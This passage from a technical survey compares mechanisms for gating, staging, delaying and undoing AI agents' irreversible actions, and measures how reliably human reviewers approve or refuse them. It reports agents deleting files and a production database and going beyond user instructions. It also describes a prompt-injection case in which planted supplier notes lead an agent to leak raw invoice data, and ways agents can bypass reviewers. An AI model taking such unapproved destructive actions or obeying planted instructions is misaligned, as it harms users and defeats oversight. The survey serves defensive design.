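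1. Terraform compares the requested configuration with its recorded state, a file that lists the infrastructure it manages. The record has serial number 41.
2. It saves a plan that names each resource it would create, change or delete.
3. A person reads the plan. In particular, they check whether Terraform would change the existing database or delete it and create a new one.
4. If the person approves, someone runs the apply command on the saved plan.
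5. Terraform compares the record's serial number with the one in the plan. If a colleague has applied another change and the record is at 42, it rejects the plan as stale.

Where the storage supports locking, Terraform locks its state record while a command runs but not while the reviewer reads the plan. Colleagues can therefore keep working during a long review, but their changes may force the reviewer to start again. This suits infrastructure teams better than a lock held overnight.

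The check covers only Terraform's own record. If a colleague changes the server by hand on the cloud provider's website, the serial number stays at 41, and Terraform accepts the plan. To catch such changes, the team can create a fresh plan just before applying the approved one and compare the two. As with any second reading, the team can still miss a change made in the short gap between creating the fresh plan and applying the approved one.

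Terraform applies a saved plan without prompting for further confirmation, so an agent that can run the apply command can bypass the reviewer. The gate has to control who can run that command or who holds the credentials it needs.

A Terraform plan is also a prediction of what will change. Some values, such as the address of a new server, don't exist until the provider creates the server, so Terraform marks them as known only after the change. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that all of its changes will happen. If the third of five changes fails, Terraform keeps the first two.

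### Atomix

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that stages the actions of agents. It connects to each tool through an adapter, a short piece of code that names the records the tool uses and says how its effects can be undone. Atomix then treats the effects differently:

- It carries out reversible effects immediately and tries to undo them if the transaction aborts.
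- It delays effects that it can hold in temporary storage, such as some file changes.
- It holds irreversible effects, such as emails and transfers, and tells the agent that they are queued.

When the agent has finished a phase of its work, Atomix seals the transaction, after which nobody can add reads or effects to it. It also has to know that no earlier work on the same records is still in progress. For this, each transaction *T* gets a number *e*(*T*), and each record *r* has a counter called its frontier. Atomix commits a sealed transaction only if

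frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every record *r* that *T* reads or changes

A record's frontier reaches 12 only when every transaction on that record numbered below 12 has committed or aborted. If the refund is number 12 and another agent's change to the order is number 11, the refund has to wait. If number 11 then changes the order, Atomix aborts the refund, and the agent can try again with the new facts.

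Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether emails went out when they should not have. They ran 500 transactions that had to abort, for one of five reasons, such as a failed tool or an outdated read:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
| Undoing effects with later actions | 400 of 500 |
| Restoring a saved state and repeating the steps | 200 of 500 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 0 of 500 |
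| Separate try, confirm and cancel code for the email tool | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 of 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails, so Atomix did not get its result by blocking everything. Two older methods did equally well once developers had written special code for the email tool. They needed about 30 to 50 lines per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much depends on those 17 lines.

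Atomix had less of an advantage in recovering from errors. When 30% of tool calls failed in τ-bench, it completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for restoring a saved state. Its own processing added 7.7 microseconds per step, which is negligible next to a model's reasoning time.

Atomix has no human approval step, but it has a pre-commit hook where developers can add their own check before the effects go out. It committed all 22 transactions that the researchers had given invalid content when there was no such check, and none when there was one. A supervisor's decision could serve as this check, but two details of the design matter.

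First, Atomix sorts effects by whether it can undo them, but an approval gate has to sort them by whether a person wants to approve them beforehand. The adapter for a refundable purchase would normally class it as reversible, at a cost. Atomix would then charge the customer's card immediately, and if the supervisor rejected the purchase in the hook, that could only trigger a refund. To hold the charge until the supervisor decides, the developer has to class the purchase as irreversible.

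Second, the hook is a poor place to wait for a person. Atomix checks for outdated reads before it runs the hook, so after a 90-second wait that check is 90 seconds old. Other transactions on the order can't commit during the wait because the frontier doesn't advance, but a colleague working outside Atomix can refund the order without Atomix detecting it. The shop should get the approval before it opens the transaction, and use the hook only to confirm that the approval is live and the order is still at version 7.

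Faults in other parts of the system can also defeat staging. Atomix let through conflicting changes in 66 of 200 trials when the record descriptions were too narrow. In all 100 trials where the researchers stopped the program just before an effect, the effect never happened. An approved refund could be lost this way, so the shop needs to compare its approvals with the payments that went out.

### Cordon

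*Cordon* treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. When the agent changes local files, Cordon applies the changes to a private copy, called shadow state. Only the agent sees these changes, and it can keep working with them. Messages and requests to outside services go to an outbox, where each entry records the recipient, the content and the earlier results that influenced it.

At the end of the task, Cordon checks these changes and messages together. If the task passes, Cordon moves the file changes to the real workspace and releases the outbox. If a person has to approve an entry, Cordon holds it until that person answers. Each approval covers one action, one recipient and a limited time. After a rejection or a timeout, Cordon discards the shadow state and cancels the pending entries.

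Reviewing the whole task can reveal a danger that no single action shows. For example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and sending messages are both routine, but together they could disclose the key. If the approval card shows that the message is based on the logs, the person approving it has a reason to check for the key.

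The developers tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an unprotected agent always caused a forbidden effect. Cordon prevented the effect in all 45, while imitations of existing defences prevented it in 14. The developers had built these workflows around risks that Cordon's rules cover, so the result shows that the mechanism works on those risks but is little evidence of how it handles risks that no rule covers. Cordon did not reduce the success rate on samples of ordinary tasks. The rate in τ-bench was 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it was 100% in both cases.

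The 45 workflows also show what the approvals cost:

| Approval policy | Average time per task | Model calls | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approvals, no Cordon | 25.6 seconds | 162 | 0 |
| Approve everything | 31.4 seconds | 119 | 45 |
| Reject risky actions | 23.6 seconds | 125 | 36 |
| Some of each | 31.1 seconds | 127 | 40 |

Excluding approval waits, tasks took about 19 seconds on average with Cordon, 24.6% to 27.9% less than without it. The waits in the "approve everything" row therefore averaged 12 to 13 seconds. A supervisor who needed 90 seconds for each of the 45 requests would raise the average task time to about 109 seconds. The time saving is unlikely to carry over to harmless work, because it came largely from stopping dangerous tasks early.

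Excluding waits, Cordon's own processing took 22% to 23% of the time, or roughly four seconds per task. That is far more than Atomix takes, partly because Cordon copies the working folder before it runs a command, which makes commands slower to start in a large project.

In exchange, the person can review what a command did to the copy. This is better than a prediction because Cordon then moves those results to the real workspace instead of running the command again. In one test, a cleanup command looked routine but deleted many files in the copy. Cordon listed the deletions, found too many, and discarded them before any real files were deleted.

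Craig had no such list before Claude Code's cleanup script ran. With Cordon, the script could have written only to the copy. But Cordon's prototype runs on macOS and Linux, and Craig used Windows.

Changes are easy to reject while they are still in the shadow state. In 15 trials with a failed step, Cordon typically discarded the changes in about four milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly every time. Restoring files with Git left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could not continue in any of the 15 trials.

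A crash during the release is harder to handle. Cordon can use a saved list to complete or reverse the file changes, but if it had begun to send a message, it may be unable to determine whether the message arrived. It resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it leaves the decision to a person.

### Can agent runs have database guarantees?

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, go further and propose agents that comply with ACID, the four properties that databases guarantee for transactions. They redefine each property for agents:

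| Property | In a database | In an agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All changes happen or none do | Effects become visible only if all required steps succeed. Otherwise the system undoes or compensates for the recoverable ones |
| Consistency | The result obeys every declared rule | The result fits the task, its limits and the available evidence |
| Isolation | Transactions running at the same time don't disturb each other | Agents don't disturb each other in ways that make their results invalid |
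| Durability | Committed changes survive a crash | Results, evidence and recovery records survive a crash |

The word "recoverable" in the first row exempts the effects that matter most to an approval gate. If the agent emails the customer to promise a refund and the refund then fails, the definition doesn't require anything to be done about the email, because it isn't recoverable. The meaning of consistency changes even more. A database can test exactly whether an order has two refunds, but software that decides whether a result fits the task has to make a judgement, which can be wrong.

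Sun and colleagues built a data-analysis agent on these principles. It repeatedly explores the data, runs code and checks the result. A small language model estimates how well the evidence supports each decision, and the agent tries again if the support is too weak. Failed attempts stay out of its memory and working folder.

On 104 analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model. With a stronger model, the agent scored 77.4% and Claude Code scored 74.2%. Keeping failed attempts out of memory and the working folder helped. When the researchers let them in, the score on one group of tasks fell from 90% to 78%.

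These are good results for data analysis, but a higher average score is not a guarantee, and a database that kept transactions atomic 75% of the time would be unusable. The new agent's results also still varied between runs, typically by about 19 points on one group of tasks, down from 31 for Claude Code. The experiments included no payments, messages to outsiders, crashes or human approvals, so they don't test the properties an approval gate would need.

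Staging effects until approval works best for files and records that one system controls. Cordon shows that software can hide changes to files until a decision and discard them completely. Outside a single system, the guarantee can be no stronger than what each service offers. Gray saw this limit in the case of a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels with different companies. Each company completes its own transaction, so the travel agent can't simply abort the trip. Gray feared that transactions, like other good ideas, might be extended to cases where they don't work.

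### Services without a prepare step

Email servers and most web services can't guarantee that they will carry out a request later. SoundGate, Atomix and Cordon can hold the request before it reaches the service, which is enough to enforce a rejection. But the service doesn't check the request until it is released, so an approved request can still fail.

The shop can include one such service in an otherwise reliable transaction by calling it last. Suppose the order database supports two-phase commit and the payment service doesn't:

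1. The supervisor approves the refund.
2. The database checks the order, locks it and votes yes.
3. The coordinator sends the refund to the payment service with an idempotency key.
4. If the payment service pays, the database records the refund. If it refuses, the database aborts.

The payment service's answer replaces the coordinator's decision. If the answer gets lost, the database must keep its lock until the coordinator finds out what happened, which it can do by repeating the request with the same key. The method fails with two such services, because the first may already have acted when the second refuses.

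### Steps that need a result that doesn't exist yet

Staging can also leave the agent without information it needs. Suppose the email to the customer should contain the refund's reference number, which the payment service creates only when it pays. While the refund awaits approval, the agent has only a notice that it is queued. The agent might invent a number, or mistake the notice for confirmation and tell the customer that the money has been sent.

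If the agent only has to copy the value, the software can use a placeholder. For example, the supervisor approves an email with the text "Reference: [number from the payment service]", and the software fills in the number after the payment. The supervisor then has to approve the placeholder and the source of its value as well as the rest of the text. Terraform does something similar when it passes the address of a new server to a later change.

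A placeholder doesn't help if the agent's next decision depends on the result. If the payment service declines the refund, the agent may want to offer store credit instead. It can't plan every later step for every possible result, and the supervisor would not want to read all those plans. The transaction has to end at the refund, and the agent can request approval for the next action once it has the result. A long task may therefore need several approvals, each with its own wait.

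Card authorisations partly avoid the problem because the bank answers before the capture. The agent learns that the card is valid and gets a real reference number while the supervisor can still refuse the charge. Services with a prepare step offer this practical advantage even when nobody needs the full protocol.

### When only part of the release succeeds

If an approved task contains several irreversible effects, the software has to release them one after another. Suppose there are *n* effects, each succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the software stops at the first failure. The release is partial if the first effect succeeds and any later one fails:

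P(partial release) = *p*(1 − *p*ⁿ⁻¹)

With five effects and a success rate of 99%, the chance is 3.9%. Retrying failed requests lowers this chance if the failures are temporary, but not if an account is closed or an address doesn't exist.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that software above the tools can't remove this risk, because the services would have to support a shared commit. Atomix retries a failed effect a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which did not.

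The order of release determines how much harm a partial result does. If the shop sends the email first and the refund fails, the customer has a false promise. Paying first is safer because the customer has the money even if the email fails, and the shop can send it again. The approval screen should show the planned order and, afterwards, the result of each effect separately. From "Refund paid, email failed", the supervisor can see what still needs attention. A single status of "approved" or "failed" could lead someone to pay the refund twice.

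## What can be repaired when review comes after the effect?

A shop can also let its support agent pay refunds immediately and have the supervisor check them later. The customer doesn't have to wait, and the supervisor sees what happened instead of predicting it. But every mistake takes effect before anyone can refuse it, so the shop has to rely on whatever repairs are still possible.

### The case for acting first

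Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for reviewing an action after it takes effect. They argue that people find it hard to predict what code will do by reading it, but can often judge the result more easily. They compare this to baking, where tasting the cake is probably better than checking the recipe. They also accept that judging an audit report may require checking how it was produced, and that the risk of unintended effects could rule out their approach in many applications.

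Craig's lost files illustrate both sides. The list of deleted files would have alarmed anyone, but it existed only once the files were gone.

A reviewer can also miss a mistake in a finished result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident, but they missed defects that caused no visible error because they ran generic checks.

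Reviewing actions after they take effect saves reviewers time only if they check fewer of them. Suppose an agent pays 200 refunds a day and each review takes 90 seconds. Checking every refund takes five hours, whether before or after payment. Checking a random tenth takes half an hour, but on average nine out of ten wrong refunds then go unnoticed.

The shop could instead skip the question whenever the software has saved a copy it can restore. Waghmare and Sufi estimated the benefit by replaying recorded agent runs and counting the questions a person would have received under their policy. There were 1,904 in 1,209 ordinary runs. Allowing file changes without a question after saving a private copy removed only one of those, plus 14 in runs where an attacker had planted instructions, which is where a question is most useful. The benefit could be larger for agents that mainly edit private files.

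### Undo and damage confinement

GoEX is a program that carries out agents' actions and offers two protections. The first is undo. To undo a request to a web service, GoEX looks up the reverse request in a list. If the list has none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new kind of action. One wrong reversal is tolerable for a draft, but for a payment it could cost the shop another $480. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the list themselves and limit the agent to the actions on it.

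For databases, GoEX offers two kinds of undo. A model can write a reverse operation, which GoEX tests on a small copy. Other users can continue working in the meantime. Alternatively, GoEX can keep the transaction open until the user confirms it. This second option gives a firm guarantee, but it is a form of staging.

The second protection, damage confinement, limits the harm from actions that nobody can undo. For example, a user may let an agent read email but not send it. GoEX also gives the agent credentials only for the services the user names in a request. A request to send a Slack message therefore doesn't give the agent access to the user's bank account, though the agent can still send the wrong message.

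*POLAR* (2026) describes two later systems that automate more of the recovery. In SagaLLM, a model prepares the reversing actions while it plans the work. In STRATUS, a separate undo agent keeps a stack of completed actions and reverses them depending on a severity score. *POLAR* objects that people can audit these rollbacks only after they have run. Its own system works out how to reverse an action before taking it, and rejects actions it rates as too hard to reverse.

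An undo command can also remove the wrong change. In Git, developers often undo the latest commit, or saved change, by moving the branch back one step. Waghmare and Sufi found that when a colleague had committed something after the agent, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented the mistake. For text files, they used software that compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. In all four test files, it removed the agent's edit and kept a later edit to another paragraph. If both edits affected the same line, the software left the file for a person.

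Restoring the agent's own memory is often not enough either. Wang and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35 of the runs, restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough. In another 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated.

### Sagas and compensating steps

Databases have an older method for reversing a chain of actions. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, wanted to avoid transactions that hold locks for hours or days. A saga divides such a transaction into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits separately and releases its locks. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ. The system guarantees that one of these two sequences will run:

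T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁, for some 0 ≤ *j* < *n*

Either all the steps succeed, or the system compensates for the completed ones in reverse order. Between steps, other people can see and use the partial results.

When review comes after the effect, the last step of a saga needs a compensation too, because the supervisor may reject the finished result. The original guarantee doesn't require one for that step, because the saga is over once it commits.

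Suppose the customer with the broken order wants a replacement, and the agent arranges it without asking:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take one item out of stock, which lowers the count from 12 to 11 | Add one to the count |
| 2 | Book a courier to deliver it | Cancel the courier |
| 3 | Email the customer that the replacement is on its way | Email the customer that the shop has cancelled it |

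An hour later, the supervisor notices that the customer's photo shows a product the shop doesn't sell, and rejects the replacement. The software works backwards:

1. It sends the second email, which tells the customer that the shop has cancelled the replacement.
2. It asks the courier to cancel. The courier has already collected the parcel and refuses.
3. It stops before changing the stock count. If it ignored the refusal and continued, the record would show 12 items with only 11 on the shelf.

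The customer now has an email announcing a cancellation, and the parcel is still coming. Undoing steps in reverse order works well for records that depend on each other, but the shop should send the correction only once it knows the outcome.

Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest two ways to continue after a failed compensation. The software can try an alternative, such as paying the courier to return the parcel, or a person can fix the problem. The saga holds no locks during the repair, so other work can continue. Retrying the failed compensation won't help here because the courier's refusal is final, and in other cases retrying can repeat the effect. In UndoBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated outside effects in 53% of trials. Compensating steps therefore need idempotency keys as much as the original steps do.

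arc42's *Saga pattern* lists a related fault, in which a charge arrives after its own refund. The charge request times out, the software compensates for it, and the delayed charge then succeeds. The software should therefore confirm what happened to the charge before it closes the case.

Longer chains are harder to reverse completely. If each compensation works 98% of the time, independently of the others, the shop can fully reverse three steps 94% of the time but ten steps only 82% of the time.

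### What compensation leaves behind

Even if every compensation succeeds, the customer has read the first email and may have thrown the broken item away because of it. The courier may keep a cancellation fee. If the agent had reserved the last item in stock, another customer may have seen "sold out" and bought from a competitor, and correcting the stock count doesn't recover that sale.

Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledged that some actions, such as firing a missile, may be impossible to compensate for. They suggested compensating for a letter with a second letter that explains the problem, and for a printed cheque with an order to the bank to stop payment. The stop order works only if it reaches the bank before the bank pays.

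To compensate for an effect, the operator first has to find it. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the shop discovers that a customer's photo was fake, it can find every refund and replacement based on that photo.

Compensating for an action also requires permission. A shop that discovers a faulty agent will probably revoke its access at once, but the software may need that access to cancel the courier. The survey found no work that tested rolling back tools' effects after the agent's authority had lapsed. A separate recovery account that the agent can't use would avoid the conflict.

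### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built a recovery system that developers can add to an agent framework without rewriting their agents. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, it does the following:

1. If the error looks temporary, it tries the call again.
2. If that doesn't help, a language model looks for an alternative tool, and RAC tries it.
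3. If that also fails, RAC works backwards through the log and compensates the completed calls.
4. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's conversation, and the agent decides what to do next.

To reverse a flight booking, RAC has to match "book flight" with its compensating action, "cancel flight", and use the right booking reference. The developer of the agent or the tool can specify how to do this. Otherwise, a language model infers it. Step 2 can bypass a person's decision because the alternative is a new action that nobody has approved, so it should go through the approval gate like any other action.

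Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain LangGraph agent, the same agent with recovery instructions in its prompt, and SagaLLM, whose published code they had to repair first. They mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran each task three times. In simulated airline customer service, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 82% for the other two, counting runs that safely gave up as successes. In telecom support, where the benchmark also reports completed tasks, RAC completed 99% of tasks and SagaLLM 2%.

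They also added three tasks with failures that the prompt didn't mention:

| Task | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the closest to a saga, because the agent has to cancel the first two bookings. RAC recorded 15 compensations for this task, although a clean run needs only two. It also used about twice as many tokens as SagaLLM, though it used fewer on most of the planning tasks. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, all four systems failed the flight task in all three runs. Perera and colleagues attribute such declines to hallucinations, but three runs are too few to establish the cause. Their results also conflict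 for one planning task, where one table gives RAC three successes out of three and another gives it one.

A more serious weakness is that RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because harmless commands such as "print" have no reverse action, and raising an error for each one would disrupt normal work. But an email tool may have no reverse action either, so RAC could report a complete rollback while the customer still has the email. It would be safer to list the tools known to be harmless and report every other uncompensated call to a person.

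RAC also always rolls back everything, so if the supervisor objected only to an expensive courier, RAC would cancel the whole replacement. A wrong refund that goes through produces no tool error to trigger the rollback, so the shop itself would have to make the supervisor's rejection trigger it.

### Delaying the point of no return

Delay keeps an action cancellable for a fixed time by moving its commit point. The system accepts the request immediately but completes it only when the time is up. Three common forms are:

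- **Soft deletion.** The service hides the data and destroys it later.
- **Unsend windows.** The mail service holds a message briefly before handing it over. Cancelling works because the message hasn't left yet.
- **Waiting periods for encryption keys.** Destroying a key makes all data encrypted with it permanently unreadable. Cloud providers therefore typically disable the key first and destroy it days or weeks later. Programs that still need the key fail during the wait, which can alert the operator in time.

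If the supervisor never responds, an approval gate blocks the action, while a delay lets it go ahead. Delays therefore suit actions that are usually right and whose mistakes someone will notice quickly.

Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case, already had a 48-hour delay for deletions in its dashboard. According to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, the software marks the volume for deletion, emails the administrators and waits. If someone cancels within 48 hours, it restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data permanently.

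Requests through Railway's API skipped this wait. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes this way on 13 April 2026, less than two weeks before the PocketOS loss. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added the same delay to its API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). It also began to delay the deletion of a volume's backups (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The delay now applies even if an agent finds a forgotten access token, but it doesn't prevent the outage, because the database is unavailable until someone restores it.

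### When the window closes unnoticed

A recovery window of *w* hours helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If people notice at random moments, after *m* hours on average, then

P(nobody notices in time) = e^(−*w*/*m*)

With a 48-hour window, the risk of noticing too late is 2% if people take 12 hours on average to notice and 87% if they take two weeks. Two days may be long enough for a live database, whose loss stops the business, but far too short for an archive that people rarely open. A 30-day window would reduce the archive's risk from 87% to 12%.

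The alert also has to reach someone who can act. According to a reply from Railway's support bot in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, customers should restore a volume through the link that Railway emails to the administrators. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 PM on Friday, the restore window closes at 6 PM on Sunday, perhaps before any administrator has read the email. An agent with access to an administrator's mailbox could delete the alert, so a second channel, such as a text message, is safer.

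A second command can end some recovery windows early. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps items for 30 days, but users can empty it immediately. An agent told to free up storage might delete a project and then empty the trash, so the command to empty it needs its own approval gate.

Soft deletion doesn't help if an agent overwrites data instead of deleting it. Suppose the agent changes every price in the shop's database, and nobody notices for ten days. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, so every remaining daily backup would contain the wrong prices. The shop would have to restore a weekly or monthly backup from before the overwrite and re-enter the legitimate changes made since that backup.

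Backups can also disappear along with the data they protect. According to Railway's *Backups*, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. If an encrypted backup uses the same key as the original, destroying that key makes both unreadable. An operator therefore needs at least one copy under a separate account and key that the agent can't use.

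## How much can the person at the gate decide?

Suppose the gate works perfectly. It holds each refund until the supervisor answers, shows the right amount and account, and checks the order again before paying. If the supervisor clicks "Approve" on every request, the shop still pays every wrong refund after a short delay.

### How often people approve

The best-known figures on real use come from two Anthropic articles. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Neither article gives the number of prompts or users behind its figure.

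A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 3% of the commands are harmful and users reject exactly those, they approve 97% and make no mistakes. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't accept everything they see. To tell habit from good judgement, a researcher has to know which requests are dangerous.

Anthropic ran a coding exercise with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

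The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product decision. In an earlier article, Anthropic was more cautious about the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's instructions. Auto mode has since become Claude Code's starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

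Evidence from code review supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The number of comments per review fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over those months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents may have improved, and better code needs fewer comments; the study has no measure of code quality that could settle this. The median time to a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which gave the facts behind an approval more time to change.

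Many users admit to approving requests out of habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners and asked 107 of them about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In the smaller *Options, Not Clicks* user study, 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

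### A two-factor model

A gate stops a harmful effect only if the effect reaches the gate in time and the person recognises the harm. If *g* is the share of harmful effects that reach the gate in time, and *r* is the share of those that the person recognises and refuses, then

share stopped = *g* × *r*

With *g* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.5, the gate stops 45% of harmful effects. Closing every forgotten path would raise *g* to 1 and the share stopped to 50%. Raising *r* to 0.9 instead would increase the share stopped to 81%. If the supervisor recognises as little as Anthropic's testers did, a gate that catches everything in time still stops only 13.6%.

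Most operators don't know their *r*, but they can measure it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. The shop could mix 20 wrong refunds into the supervisor's queue, with the payment tool set to ignore them. If the supervisor catches 12, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. That interval is wide, so a useful estimate requires more planted errors.

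### Gating everything or only irreversible effects

Gating more actions raises *g*, but each extra question takes attention and may lower *r*. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with a reviewer who tires. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

With a capacity *C* of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points per review until it levels off at 20%. On 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw every action. The best setting sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The simulation shows how fatigue would affect a gate, but it doesn't measure how fast real people tire, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve.

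Irreversible actions are the obvious ones to require human approval for, and they may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At 90 seconds per call, a person would need 25 hours to review 1,000 calls, but only 12 minutes to review the eight expected to be irreversible.

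This estimate is uncertain because Claude classified the calls from their context, and privacy rules prevented people from inspecting the underlying data. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from tests. The sample is drawn from individual calls, so long coding sessions with many file edits weigh heavily in it. The study also reports that 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, but Anthropic treats its figures on human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

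The share of actions that need a person's approval also depends on the policy and the work. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed ordinary runs under their policy, which also requires approval for compensable effects, 22% of the calls needed approval.

The testers' results allow a rough comparison of the two approaches for irreversible harm. Suppose that a gate on everything leaves the supervisor at the 5% recognition rate of long sessions, and a selective gate keeps it at the early 17%. Suppose also that the selective gate fails to classify 14% of irreversible effects correctly:

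| Gate | *g* | *r* | Irreversible harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| On everything | 1.00 | 0.05 | 5% |
| On irreversible effects only | 0.86 | 0.17 | 15% |

The selective gate does better if it catches more than 29% (0.05 / 0.17) of the harmful irreversible effects. But it lets every harmful reversible effect through, and someone has to notice and repair each one.

Asking people fewer questions doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of those seven. People in another group first set their own rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They saw 10.9 questions on average but blocked 40% of the seven.

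The second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it was asked about. The data don't show why. Eighteen actions are too few to tire anyone much, so the experiment is weak evidence about a full working day. It does show that an operator can't assume a higher *r* just because the gate requests approval less often.

### Who classifies the effects?

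A selective gate depends on someone deciding in advance which effects are irreversible. A tool's maker can label it, but the operator may disagree with the label. Waghmare and Sufi compared tool makers' hints with their own draft labels for 481 tools and found differences for 118. For 61 of these, the difference determined whether a person would be asked. Under the hints, a person would not have been asked about 20 tools for which the draft labels required a question, and would have been asked about 41 for which they did not.

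An industry can also write its own list. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* defines twelve classes of action, from reading records to creating other agents. It counts regulatory filings as irreversible because they have legal effect, whereas a general list might treat a filing as an ordinary upload.

If the classification misses an irreversible effect, nobody gets a chance to refuse it. Each harmless action it flags sends the supervisor an unnecessary question, and enough of these can fill the queue. Yan also tested a language model that classified tools from their descriptions. It missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

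If the same error rates applied to 1,000 calls with eight irreversible ones, the gate would catch about seven of the eight and also flag about 40 harmless ones. About six out of seven questions would be false alarms. The total of 47 questions is close to the point at which Anthropic's testers caught only about 5%. Treating every unknown tool as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do, is safe for the first call, but someone should classify the tool soon to keep the number of questions down.

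The text of a shell command may not be enough to classify its effect, as with the two projects that shared the command "npm run build". *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs the command in a sandbox without network access. A language model then judges the observed effects, and Caper either keeps or reverses them.

In tests that hid harm inside ordinary-looking tools, 7.8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with six other systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Like Cordon's private copy, the sandbox helps with files but not with refunds.

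### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose the shop requires approval only for refunds above $100. The agent refunds one customer $96 five times, $480 in total, and no request reaches the supervisor. A running total per customer would catch this. In other harmful sequences, the final request does reach the supervisor, but nothing in it looks wrong.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, the user has to connect the file to the earlier copying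 step and to the original restriction.

Their Cumulative Consent Ledger makes this connection in four steps:

1. A recorder logs every tool call with its actual arguments and effects. It doesn't rely on the agent's own account.
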